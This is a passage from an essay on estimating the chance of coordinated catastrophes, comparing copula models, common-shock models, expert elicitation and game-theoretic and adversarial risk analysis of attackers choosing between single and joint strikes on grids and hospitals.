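Suppose the first score in the Gaussian copula is very high, at x. The second score is then normally distributed around ρx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), however large x is. To be as extreme as the first, the second score has to exceed its own average by (1 − ρ)x, which is

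x × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

standard deviations. This number keeps growing with x unless ρ is exactly 1, so the probability of a matching extreme falls towards zero. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of one event given the other is 13% for 1-in-100 events but only 5.4% for 1-in-1,000 events. In the t copula the spread of the second score grows along with x, so the chance levels off. With 4 degrees of freedom it is still 26% for 1-in-1,000 events.

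The Gaussian copula is poorly suited to catastrophe models because it treats events as closer to independent the rarer they are. A campaign, or any other common cause, makes the assumption of independence least accurate for rare disasters.

Zero correlation doesn't guarantee independence either. Embrechts and colleagues give an example with two countries. The result in country A is a random number, and the result in country B is the same number with its sign decided by a coin toss. The correlation is zero because the countries move together half the time and in opposite directions the other half. But when country A has one of its worst 1% of years, country B has a 50% chance of having one too. The probability that both have such a year is therefore 0.5%, fifty times what it would be if the countries were independent.

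### Li's model and the crisis of 2007–08

The Gaussian copula became notorious through collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool many debts and divide the losses among investors in slices. In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David Li defined the correlation between two borrowers as the correlation between their times until default. Banks could then value a whole pool quickly by linking these times with a Gaussian copula. Haugh describes this as the model of choice for CDOs up to and even beyond the financial crisis.

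He illustrates it with a pool of 125 bonds. Each bond has a score made of a shared part M, which stands for the state of the economy, and a part Z of its own:

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

A bond defaults if its score falls below a threshold set to match its default probability. The riskiest slice bears the first three defaults, the middle slice the next three, and the senior slice any from the seventh onwards. Suppose each bond has a 1% chance of defaulting, so the pool averages 1.25 defaults. If the bonds are independent, the senior slice has about a 0.03% chance of losing money. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance is 4.4%, about 150 times higher, although the average number of defaults is the same.

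In 2007 and 2008, the senior slices of many mortgage pools lost much of their value. In *‘The formula that killed Wall Street’*, MacKenzie and Spears draw on 114 interviews with market participants and describe Gaussian copula models as "centrally involved in the credit crisis". An opinion piece from INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, complained that the model typically produced "bland" estimates of how defaults were correlated.

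The copula was part of the problem, because it has no tail dependence and its simplest version uses one correlation for all 7,750 pairs of bonds. But modellers could still choose a higher correlation, and using 0.3 in the example above would have made the risk clear.

Bad inputs could do even more damage. If the true default probability in the example were 5% instead of 1%, the senior slice would have a 43% chance of losing money even if the bonds were independent. Many estimates of mortgage defaults relied on years when house prices were rising, and a t copula would not have corrected them. Many of the worst-hit CDOs also pooled slices of other mortgage securities. Each slice was already protected against scattered defaults, so its main remaining risk was a general fall in the housing market, which they all shared. Correlations suited to ordinary company bonds were far too low for such a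 pool.

Incentives made it harder to correct either problem. In a companion article, MacKenzie and Spears find that investment banks used the model for communication, risk control and especially setting bonuses. A model that determines people's pay is hard to replace, even if its users know its faults. An episode in 2005 that traders called "the correlation crisis" had also served as a warning. In *The function that f**ked the world?*, Khan quotes a Wired article reporting that banks dismissed warnings partly because the managers who could have stopped the trade didn't understand the technical arguments and were making too much money to stop.

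A better copula would therefore probably not have prevented the crisis. The default rates correspond to the marginals in a catastrophic risk estimate, and an assessor who argues about which copula family to use while using marginals that leave out attacks would be repeating the bankers' mistake.

### Common shocks

A campaign leaves nearly every year unchanged and changes one year completely, rather than making all years slightly more correlated. In 1967 the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a model that suits this pattern better. In their model, shocks arrive at random in several separate streams. The shocks in one stream might cause only a pandemic, those in another only a grid failure, and those in a third both at once. Three disasters need seven streams, one for each disaster alone, one for each pair and one for all three. The beta-factor model from nuclear engineering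 is a simple case in which every shared shock disables every component.

The campaign model fits this form. Each disaster has a 50% chance in a campaign, so of the 1,000 campaigns in a million years, 125 cause all three disasters, 125 cause each possible pair, 125 cause each disaster alone, and 125 cause none. Accidents add their own shocks.

A Gaussian copula can match this model's probabilities for each disaster and each pair, but it underestimates the chance of all three happening together. With a correlation of about 0.19 between the hidden scores, each pair coincides in 350 years in a million, as in the model, but all three coincide in only 24, when the true figure is 126. An analyst could easily confuse the correlation of the scores with the correlation between the disasters themselves, recorded as yes or no, which is only 0.023. Using that number for the scores would reduce the estimate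 for all three to less than 2 in a million.

Timing also favours common shocks. If an adversary causes three disasters in one week, a common-shock model records three disasters in one week. With a Gaussian copula between waiting times, as in Li's model, the chance that two disasters arrive at almost the same moment shrinks towards zero as the interval gets shorter. With common shocks it doesn't. However short the period, a pandemic in it still implies at least a 2.4% chance of a grid failure in the same period, because campaigns that cause both account for 2.4% of all pandemics. (This assumes that both parts of a campaign strike within the period.)

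Engineering experience gives some support for modelling shared causes explicitly. Ferson and colleagues note that common-cause failures often dominate random hardware failures. The assumptions in a common-shock model are also easier to debate than a correlation. Few people could defend a correlation of 0.19 rather than 0.12, but an expert can say which state, supplier or AI system could produce a given shock. If nobody can name a cause for a stream of shocks, an assessor can set it to zero.

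The number of streams grows quickly with the number of disasters, reaching 63 for six. The standard model also assumes that shocks arrive at a constant rate and that one shock has no effect on the next. These assumptions are reasonable for earthquakes but less so for attackers who wait for vigilance to fade.

### Asking experts about dependence

Records of joint catastrophes are too sparse to estimate any of these models, so the estimates have to come from experts. Asking them for a correlation coefficient rarely works well, since few people have an intuition for one. Conditional probabilities are easier to judge. For example, experts can be asked in how many of 100 years with a severe pandemic they would also expect a long grid failure.

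Even with good questions, an expert may give answers that no probability distribution could satisfy, or too few answers to determine one. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) proposes a method to address both problems. The interviewer starts with broad questions and moves towards the extremes, including only one condition in each question. Before each answer, the interviewer uses a linear program to find the range of values consistent with the earlier answers, and tells the expert that range. If more than one distribution fits the final set of answers, the method chooses the one closest to independence.

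The study tested this on a real problem in terrorism insurance. Sixteen specialists from insurers, catastrophe modellers and related firms first estimated how many terrorist attacks there would be in Central Asia and in Western Europe in 2017. This step has to come first because experts who start from different marginals are answering different questions about dependence. A single expert in terrorism modelling then judged the link between the regions. One question was how likely Western Europe was to exceed its median of 62 attacks if Central Asia exceeded its median of 73. The expert said 50%, which is what independence implies.

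Before answering, the expert worked backwards from an extreme year in Central Asia to the events that could cause it, and then forwards to their effects in Western Europe. The final distribution was close to independent, with a slight negative dependence. The expert explained that different groups were active in the two regions, and that the regions differed in their vulnerabilities and their counter-terrorism and intelligence capabilities.

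This result is plausible for two regions with separate groups, but it is one person's judgement about the number of attacks, most of them small. It is little evidence of whether one capable adversary would coordinate several disasters. Two of the published answers also cannot both be right, perhaps because of a misprint. Given an extreme year in Central Asia, the probability of more than 225 attacks in Western Europe is listed as higher than the probability of more than 197.

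Filling the gaps with the distribution closest to independence is risky when there may be an adversary. Suppose experts gave the correct probability of each disaster and each pair of disasters in the campaign model, but nobody asked them about all three. The distribution closest to independence that fits their answers would put the triple disaster at about 33 in a million, roughly a quarter of the true figure. An assessor should therefore also ask how likely a major war would be in a year with both a severe pandemic and a long grid failure. In the campaign model the answer is 36%, which would be hard to guess from the pair probabilities. Experts should also say what they imagine has happened in such a year, because those who picture two accidents will give very different numbers from those who picture an attack.

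### When an adversary chooses the dependence

Modelling dependence with a copula means assuming that the dependence between disasters stays the same whatever people do. This is a fair approximation for a typhoon, but an adversary can look at the defences before deciding which disasters to combine, so the dependence can change when the defences do.

Suppose an adversary attempts to cause two of three disasters together 300 times in a million years, 100 times for each pair. A government learns from its copula that a pandemic combined with a grid failure would do the most harm, and makes that pair impossible. If the dependence between the other pairs stayed fixed, attempts would fall from 300 to 200. But the adversary may move its attempts to the other two pairs, 150 each, keeping the total at 300. In that case the copula, though correct when the analyst estimated it, is wrong once the government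 acts on it.

*Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* sets out the objection that ordinary risk analysis can defeat its own purpose, because attackers who anticipate which target the defender considers most likely can avoid it. The study therefore recommends that experts break their judgements down into the attackers' motives, resources and capabilities and the defenders' vulnerabilities. It also reports that a commercial terrorism model from RMS, which relies on expert judgement in this way, neglects dependence between targets.

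Copulas have been more useful for cyber losses, where records are plentiful. In 2018, Martin Eling and Kwangmin Jung fitted them to losses from data breaches and found dependence between industries and between types of breach. Insurers can use such results to decide how much capital to hold against next year's breaches, as long as attackers keep behaving much as they did. There is no comparable record of a pandemic, a national grid failure and a major war happening together, so a copula for those three would have to be based on expert judgement.

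An assessor can still use several copulas to test how much an estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check. If three disasters each have a 1% chance, the chance of all three happening is one in a million under independence, but 366 in a million under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. If the decision is the same across that range, the choice of copula doesn't matter. Otherwise, the assessor needs better evidence about what could make the disasters coincide, which for a deliberate campaign means evidence about the adversary. A copula could reasonably describe the natural links between disasters, with a separate common-shock term for campaigns. The assessor should revise the rate of that term whenever the defences change.

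## Deriving attack probabilities from the attacker's choices

To revise the rate of campaigns when defences change, an assessor needs to know how an adversary would respond. The assessor can ask experts for a new probability each time, or can describe what the adversary wants, knows and can do, and then calculate which action would suit it best. The second method derives the probability of an attack from the adversary's choices, so the probability can change with the defences. It can also show whether the adversary would rather cause one disaster or several.

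### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006

Proponents of the two approaches disagreed over the US Department of Homeland Security's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. The department borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Its analysts built an event tree, a diagram that branches at each successive event and has a probability on every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence. The probability on a branch can depend on the branches before it, so the method doesn't assume that the events are independent.

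The tree had 17 stages. Some were decisions by the terrorists, such as the type of target, and others were chances for the authorities to stop them. The analysts treated every stage as a random event and asked experts for thousands of probabilities. A typical path had a probability of about one in 10 billion and led to tens of thousands of deaths.

A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in 2008 in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. Its main objection was that the tree treated terrorists' choices as chance events. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the estimated deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would pick that agent would stay the same. To give sensible probabilities, the experts would have had to work through the terrorists' whole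 decision in their heads, and the committee saw no evidence that they had. It concluded that for decisions this complex, the probability of an attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

The assessment also left out most coordinated attacks. It considered no attack with more than one agent, and counted several simultaneous attacks as one. For attacks in sequence, the analysts used an incorrect formula for the expected number before the authorities stopped the group. If a group has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected number, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The formula gave 1.25, and a replacement in later briefing materials gave 91. The committee recommended dropping this stage, partly because a first attack would change all the other probabilities in the tree. Dropping it removes the error but leaves the assessment unable to include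 a campaign of successive attacks.

The National Research Council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it, and described three other ways to model terrorists' decisions. One was a decision tree, which has the same shape as an event tree but lets the attacker and the defender choose at some of the branches. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) developed such a model in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. The defender invests in protection, the attacker then chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance still determines some events, such as whether anyone detects the attack in time. Analysts solve the tree backwards, finding the attacker's best option for each possible investment and then picking the investment that leaves the least harm.

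An example shows why the results differ. Suppose three possible attacks would kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people on average, and experts consider them equally likely. An event tree gives an average of 370 deaths per attack. An attacker who wants as many deaths as possible would choose the third, so the decision tree gives 1,000. Now suppose a vaccine cuts the third attack's average death toll to 50. With the same probabilities, the event tree gives 53 deaths, but the attacker would switch to the second attack, so the decision tree gives 100.

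*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* used only illustrative data, so its main result is a method for calculating the current risk and how much each investment would reduce it after the attacker responds. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) applied event trees, decision trees and game theory to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It found that experts struggle to judge an attacker's choices directly, especially when the attacker adapts, and that the adversary models show how this adaptation shifts the risk. The 2008 committee accepted that assuming an attacker who exploits every weakness gives a conservative estimate, and it didn't expect anyone to predict what terrorists would actually do.

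### What the attacker can find out

A decision tree can still predict the wrong attack if the attacker knows more than the defender. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks, A and B. Both sides initially believe A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. The attacker can attempt only one and wants only to succeed. Without any defence, a successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can either defend heavily against one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or defend lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

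If the attacker learns nothing more, it will choose B. Defending heavily against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while the light defence saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000), so the defender should concentrate on B.

But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, the attacker goes ahead with B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The heavy defence of B still saves 540,000 lives, because it does nothing against A. The light defence now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. Splitting the defence is now the better choice, even though the defender's knowledge of A and B has not changed.

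In a third case the attacker can research both attacks, and prefers A if both would work. It then attempts A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise stays at home. The expected deaths under each defence are:

| Defence | No useful research | Research on B only | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
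| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Depending on the research, the probability of attack A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, and all three values fit everything the defender knows. Brown and Cox call these possible probabilities an uncertainty set. They recommend robust choice, which means picking the defence whose worst expected result across the set is least bad. Here that is the light defence, which leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths, while the heavy defence of B could leave 342,000.

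The light defence is the cautious choice, but it leads to 60,000 more deaths if the attacker can't do any useful research. A defender who is unsure only whether the attacker can research B should still concentrate on B unless the chance of such research is above 62.5%. Robust choice ignores these odds, which makes sense if nobody can estimate them but is wasteful otherwise.

Brown and Cox also argue that better information for the attacker may reduce the threat, because an attacker who has researched both plans attacks only 72% of the time. In their example, though, the lower attack rate doesn't reduce expected deaths, because the attacker skips only attacks that would have failed. Without any defence, the expected deaths are 720,000 whether the attacker can research both plans or only B, and 600,000 if it can research neither.

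### How a risk ranking can change the attack

An attacker may also learn from the defender's analysis. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so it chooses the middle one. The ranking is therefore self-defeating, because putting an attack in the top two reduces its probability to zero.

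A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. If an attacker has no idea which plan would work and copies the defender's ranking of the plans most likely to succeed, whatever the experts put first will happen, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The experts might produce the same list in both cases, so no one can tell from the list alone whether it is right. Keeping the ranking secret avoids both problems, but a defender who builds defences based on it partly reveals it.

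Even accurate records can mislead a defender about where an attacker would go next. Brown and Cox imagine two types of attack carried out by two groups, elite and ordinary:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

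Both groups succeed nearly twice as often with B as with A. A's overall success rate is about four times B's only because the elite attackers have mostly used A. A defender who has only the totals would conclude that A is more likely to succeed, and would strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences pushed everyone to B, and each group kept its past success rate with B, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

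The same error can arise with campaigns. If capable states have so far attacked only communications networks, and criminals have mostly attacked hospitals, the records would understate how vulnerable hospitals are to a capable state.

### The defence of probabilistic analysis

Ezell and colleagues had defended the department's general approach in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. When Brown and Cox objected, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. He complained that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work at full scale, and that Brown and Cox had no proof for their suggestion that analysts do worse than random guessing.

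Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of something only the attacker knows. They also pointed out that one small example can disprove a general claim, and repeated Cox's argument that correlations can reverse the rankings from the threat formula. On expert judgement, they cited a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Ezell had mentioned an American crisis-forecasting system with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found a naive model could nearly meet the system's targets, mostly by assuming that conflicts would continue as before. Such a model would miss every new conflict.

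Ezell and colleagues seem right in principle. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can research plan B can still assign a probability to that possibility. If it is 50%, the probability of attack A is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which the defender can use like any other probability. The example shows that ignoring the attacker's research is dangerous, but not that probabilities can't account for it.

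Brown and Cox are more convincing about what experts can do in practice. An expert who has to supply thousands of probabilities is unlikely to work out, for each one, what the attacker might have learned by then. Their evidence on experts is weakened by Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, in which some people predicted political events much better than chance. But most of the tournament questions were about events that would be settled within about a year, and forecasters got regular feedback, so they had a kind of practice that nobody has had with attack campaigns.

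### A leader-follower game

Game theory models the attacker's response explicitly. In a Stackelberg (leader-follower) game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing its own. The defender usually leads, because large defences are hard to hide for long.

Consider a government that can protect its electricity grid, protect its hospitals or half-protect both. An attacker has one team. If the whole team strikes a single target, it has a 50% chance of success with no protection, 30% with half-protection and 10% with full protection. If the team splits up to strike both targets, its chance at each falls to 20%, 12% or 4%, and the two strikes succeed or fail independently. One failure does 100 units of harm. If both targets fail, the harm is 1,000, because hospitals without power lose patients whom they could otherwise have saved. The attacker wants to do as much harm as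 possible. With these illustrative numbers, the expected harm is:

| Defence | Strike the grid | Strike the hospitals | Strike both | Attacker's best response | Chance that the attack makes both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 72 | Both | 4% |
| Protect the grid | 10 | 50 | 30.4 | Hospitals | 0 |
| Protect the hospitals | 50 | 10 | 30.4 | Grid | 0 |
| Half-protect both | 30 | 30 | 35.5 | Both | 1.4% |

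To minimise expected harm, the government should half-protect both targets, which limits that harm to 35.5. But of the three active defences, only this one makes a joint attack the attacker's best response. If such an attacker appeared once in 1,000 years, the annual chance of a double failure would rise by about 14 in a million. Protecting only the grid would remove that added risk because the attacker would strike the hospitals alone, but expected harm would be higher. The best defence therefore depends on whether the government cares more about total harm or about both targets failing together.

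The attacker's choice between one target and two follows from a simple comparison. Let V be the harm from one failure, W the harm from both, s the chance of success when the whole team strikes one target, and t the chance at each target when it splits. If the two targets are equally well protected, striking both is better when:

2t(1 − t)V + t²W > sV

If the harms add up, so that W is twice V, this reduces to 2t > s. Splitting the team is then better for the attacker only if each half has more than half of the whole team's chance of success. In the example, each half has only 40% of the whole team's chance, so the attacker would strike one target. The joint attack becomes worthwhile because the harms compound. With half-protection, this requires W to exceed about 617, or six times the harm from a single failure.

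An attacker with enough people to send a full team to each target doesn't face this trade-off. It will strike both, because a second strike adds harm without weakening the first. Half-protecting both targets then leaves 132 units of expected harm and a 9% chance that both fail, compared with 100 units and a 5% chance if only one is protected. The defender now does better by concentrating protection on one target than by spreading it across both, only because the attacker has more staff. If AI eases the shortage of expert attackers, as Sulmeyer expects, a defence designed for today's attackers could become the wrong one.

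Secrecy helps the government against the attacker with one team. Suppose the government tosses a coin to decide which target to protect, and the attacker knows about the coin but not how it landed. Against the single team, the expected harm falls to 30.4 and the chance of a double failure is 0.8%. Against the attacker with two teams, the expected harm is 100, the same as for protecting one target openly. On expected harm, the coin toss is therefore at least as good as any defence in the table against either attacker, so a government that doesn't know which one it faces could choose it without estimating the odds of each. Secrecy is more practical for patrols and inspections than for defences an attacker can easily see.

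### Attackers who need one success and attackers who need them all

Real players can divide their resources more finely than this. In a Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel first described in 1921, two players divide limited resources among several contests. Whoever commits more to a contest wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, survey recent work on these games, including a version in which the defender loses unless it holds every target. The defender has a budget X, the attacker has a budget Y, and there are n targets. Each budget limits only average spending, which makes the game much easier to solve. In equilibrium, when neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's chance of holding every target is:

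- X/(2nY), if X is less than nY
- 1 − nY/(2X), otherwise

The defender spends the same random amount on each of its n targets, while the attacker puts everything into one target picked at random. The defender does only as well as it would if it had one target and the attacker's budget were multiplied by n. With equal budgets, it has a 50% chance of holding a single target, a 17% chance of holding all three if it has three, and a 5% chance of holding all ten if it has ten. To hold all three targets with 90% probability, it needs 15 times the attacker's budget.

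This weakest-link result describes an attacker that needs only one success, but to cause a triple disaster, an attacker has to win all three contests, and the defender can prevent it by winning any one. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) study both situations in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*. In every equilibrium of their model, the attacker strikes a single target if one breach is enough, and every target if all of them must fall.

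Swapping the players in Paarporn and Marden's formula gives the probability of a triple disaster, which is 1/6 (16.7%) when the budgets are equal. In this equilibrium, the attacker saves its resources two-thirds of the time. Otherwise it strikes all three targets with equal force, while the defender guards one at random. Half of those attacks succeed at all three targets, and the other half fail only at the guarded one.

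Each target therefore falls 28% of the time. Multiplying the three marginal probabilities would give a joint probability of 2.1%, about one-eighth of the true figure. The dependence arises without any assumed correlation, entirely because an attacker that gains only from a triple disaster has no reason to strike one target alone.

### Whether to spread or concentrate the defence

The best way to divide a defence budget also depends on whether an attacker chooses the target. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compare defences against random and strategic risks, assuming that each unit of spending at a site reduces damage by a fixed amount. They find that spending should be concentrated on the sites where it does the most good if the risk is random, but spread to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if there is an attacker. Neither approach matches the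 common practice of dividing money in proportion.

For example, suppose two towns would each suffer 100 units of damage if struck, and a government can buy 50 units of protection in total. A storm will strike the first town with probability 70% and the second with probability 30%. Protecting only the first leaves expected damage of 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100, or 65, while an even split leaves 75. If an attacker chooses the town instead, protecting only the first leads the attacker to strike the second and do 100 units of damage, so the even split is better.

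That advice suits an attacker that strikes one place. A government that mainly fears several disasters happening together may do better to make one of them very hard to cause, because they can't all happen together more often than the rarest one happens. In the grid and hospital example, this was the right policy against an attacker with two full teams. It leaves the other systems exposed to ordinary attacks, so it makes sense only if the combination would be far worse than the same disasters happening separately.

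### Where the models can go wrong

Real attackers may not find the best strategy, or look for it. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested whether human players behave as theory predicts. In one version of the game, the larger force always won, and theory predicts that the attacker strikes one random target. Attackers did so more than 80% of the time. In the other version, a larger force only improved the odds of winning, and theory predicts an attack on every target. According to Kovenock and Roberson, attackers did that less than 30% of the time, and struck a single random target almost 45% of the time.

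So players followed the theory well when its best strategy was simple, but often kept to the simple strategy when another was better. Human attackers might therefore combine targets less often than would best serve their aims. It would be risky to assume the same of an AI system that can calculate the better strategy.

The results also depend on knowing what the attacker values. In the grid and hospital game, suppose the attacker values a double failure at 600 units instead of 1,000. Against the half-protected targets, a joint attack is then worth 29.8 units to the attacker and a single strike is worth 30. The attacker switches to a single strike, and the chance that it makes both targets fail drops from 1.4% to zero. A game with known payoffs assumes the attacker always chooses the most valuable option, however narrow the margin, so a small error about the attacker's values can cause a large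 error in the joint probability.

An assessor can soften this by treating the payoff as uncertain. If there is a 70% chance that the attacker values a double failure at more than 617, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 1.4%, or about 1%. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* notes that standard game theory assumes common knowledge. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption and treats the attacker's whole decision as uncertain.

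Some games have more than one equilibrium, so the same inputs can support very different estimates. This matters less when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, because every equilibrium then gives the same expected result, and more when several defenders depend on one another. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, describe two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. Screening costs 185 and a bomb does 1,000 units of damage. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb onto its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline, which doesn't check transferred bags.

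Screening costs each airline 185 units. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200 units and is worth the cost. If the other doesn't, an airline that screens could still lose a plane to a transferred bag, so screening saves only 180 and isn't worth it. The outcome is therefore stable if both airlines screen or if neither does. When both screen, each pays 185 and faces no risk. When neither screens, each has a 28% chance of losing a plane and an expected loss of 280, but neither would gain by screening alone.

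Hospitals, electricity companies and ministries could be in the same position if a breach at one lets an attacker into the others. An assessor would then need to find out whether each of them is investing in security, because their costs and risks alone don't determine this. Heal and Kunreuther find that in larger groups, persuading one well-placed firm to invest can sometimes make it worthwhile for all the others to invest too.

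## Modelling the adversary's decision under uncertainty

Adversarial risk analysis, like game theory, assumes that the attacker picks its best option, but it treats the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs as uncertain. The result is a probability for each possible attack. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. List the attacker's possible actions, including doing nothing.
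2. State beliefs about the attacker as probability distributions. These cover what it would gain from each outcome, what an attack would cost it and how likely it thinks each attack is to succeed.
3. Draw one value from each distribution, which gives one fully specified attacker.
4. Work out which action that attacker would choose.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which attackers choose an action is the probability of that action.
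6. Do the same for each possible defence, and pick the defence with the best expected result.

### A worked example with three actions

In the example of the electricity grid and the hospitals, an attacker with one team can do nothing, attack one target or attempt a joint campaign against both. As before, one failure is worth 100 points to the attacker, and the whole team has a 50% chance of causing it. The analyst doesn't know W, the value to the attacker of both failing together, and treats every number from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely. The attacker loses K points to preparation and expected punishment if it attacks one target, and 2K if it attempts a campaign. K could be anything from 0 to 500.

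This time the grid and the hospitals share a weakness, such as a common supplier's login, which gives a campaign a 40% chance of making both fail and otherwise achieves nothing. If the government removes the weakness, the team has to split up as before, with a 20% chance at each target, so both fail 4% of the time and exactly one fails 32% of the time. The attacker's expected gains are:

- no attack: 0
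- one attack: 50 − K
- campaign with the shared weakness: 0.4W − 2K
- campaign without it: 0.04W + 32 − 2K

Four simulated attackers might look like this:

| W | K | One attack | Campaign, with the weakness | Best choice | Campaign, without it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 | 40 | 340 | Campaign | 48 | Campaign |
| 200 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Campaign | 0 | One attack |
| 600 | 80 | −30 | 80 | Campaign | −104 | No attack |
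| 500 | 300 | −250 | −400 | No attack | −548 | No attack |

With beliefs this simple, one can calculate what a long simulation would show. Out of 10,000 runs, on average:

| | With the weakness | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7,875 | 9,000 |
| One attack | 187 | 879 |
| Campaign | 1,938 | 121 |
| Both targets fail | 775 | 5 |

Removing the weakness cuts the probability of a campaign from 19.4% to 1.2%. These figures assume that such an attacker exists and has the opportunity. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the annual chance of a campaign, c, falls from about 0.19% to 0.012%.

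The two targets fail together about 160 times less often, because a campaign against both is 10 times less likely to succeed and attackers are 16 times less likely to find it worthwhile. An analyst who kept the probability of a campaign fixed would have found only the factor of 10. Some of the attackers who give up on the campaign attack a single target instead, so single attacks become nearly five times as common.

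The factor of 16 depends on the attacker knowing about the repair. If the government repairs the weakness secretly, attackers still choose a campaign in 19.4% of runs. If they then fall back on two separate attacks, both targets fail in about 78 runs out of 10,000 instead of 5.

These probabilities depend on the assumed ranges. If K could be anything up to 1,000, both campaign probabilities would halve, but the repair would still reduce the probability by the same factor. The simulation also draws W and K independently, although attackers who most want a general collapse may care least about punishment. If the highest values of W always came with the lowest values of K, the campaign probability after the repair would be 4.1% instead of 1.2%.

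### Comparison with a game equilibrium

A game with known payoffs requires a single value for W and a single value for K. If we use their averages, 500 and 250, the attacker's best choice is to do nothing, whether or not the weakness exists. The game then gives a campaign probability of zero, because it leaves out the attackers who would choose a campaign, who are far from average.

Game theory can also include uncertainty, through Bayesian games. In these games, each player has a private type, and all players share the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, show that a Bayesian game and adversarial risk analysis lead to the same defence if the attacker sees the defence before acting. The practical difference is that adversarial risk analysis includes a procedure for working out the types and their probabilities.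 If neither side sees the other's move first, the two methods can lead to different defences.

They can also disagree if the defender knows something the attacker doesn't. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua, 2012) describes a defender whose resources are split equally between two sites. A site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the resources. The attacker will strike one site, and it can see any resources the defender moves but not the original division. If it knew the original division, the defender could do no better than an equal split, and the attacked site would survive half the time.

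But this defender thinks the attacker overestimates what Site 1 started with. The simulation recommends moving 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2 in plain view. The attacker then strikes Site 2 with an estimated probability of 94%, and the attacked site survives about 63% of the time. If the defender has misjudged the attacker and it strikes Site 1, that site has only a 35% chance of surviving. Adversarial risk analysis can help the defender exploit a mistake the attacker is likely to make, while the equal split guarantees a 50% chance of survival even if the defender knows nothing about the attacker.

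### Levels of reasoning

An attacker that can't see the defence has to guess it. Its guess depends on what it thinks the defender expects it to do, which depends on what it thinks the defender thinks the attacker expects, and so on. Game theorists avoid this regress by assuming that both sides' beliefs are common knowledge, which is unrealistic for enemies who hide their plans.

An alternative is to assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent at all, a level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent. Suppose the defender can guard either the grid or the hospitals, and the grid is the obvious target:

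- A level-0 attacker strikes the grid, and a level-0 defender guards it.
- A level-1 attacker expects a guard at the grid and strikes the hospitals.
- A level-2 attacker expects a level-1 defender, who would also guard the grid, so it strikes the hospitals too.
- A level-3 attacker expects a level-2 defender, who would guard the hospitals, so it strikes the grid.

An analyst who thinks 30% of attackers are at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 30% at level 2 would put the chance of an attack on the hospitals at 70%. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. That evidence may not apply to an AI system. If the 30% at level 2 were at level 3 instead, the grid would be the more likely target, at 60%.

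The analyst can assign probabilities to different ways the attacker might reason. Banks and colleagues suggest, for example, giving equal probability to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, a level-0 attacker and a level-1 attacker. They call uncertainty about how the attacker reasons "concept uncertainty", to distinguish it from uncertainty about the attacker's values and from chance in the outcome of an attack.

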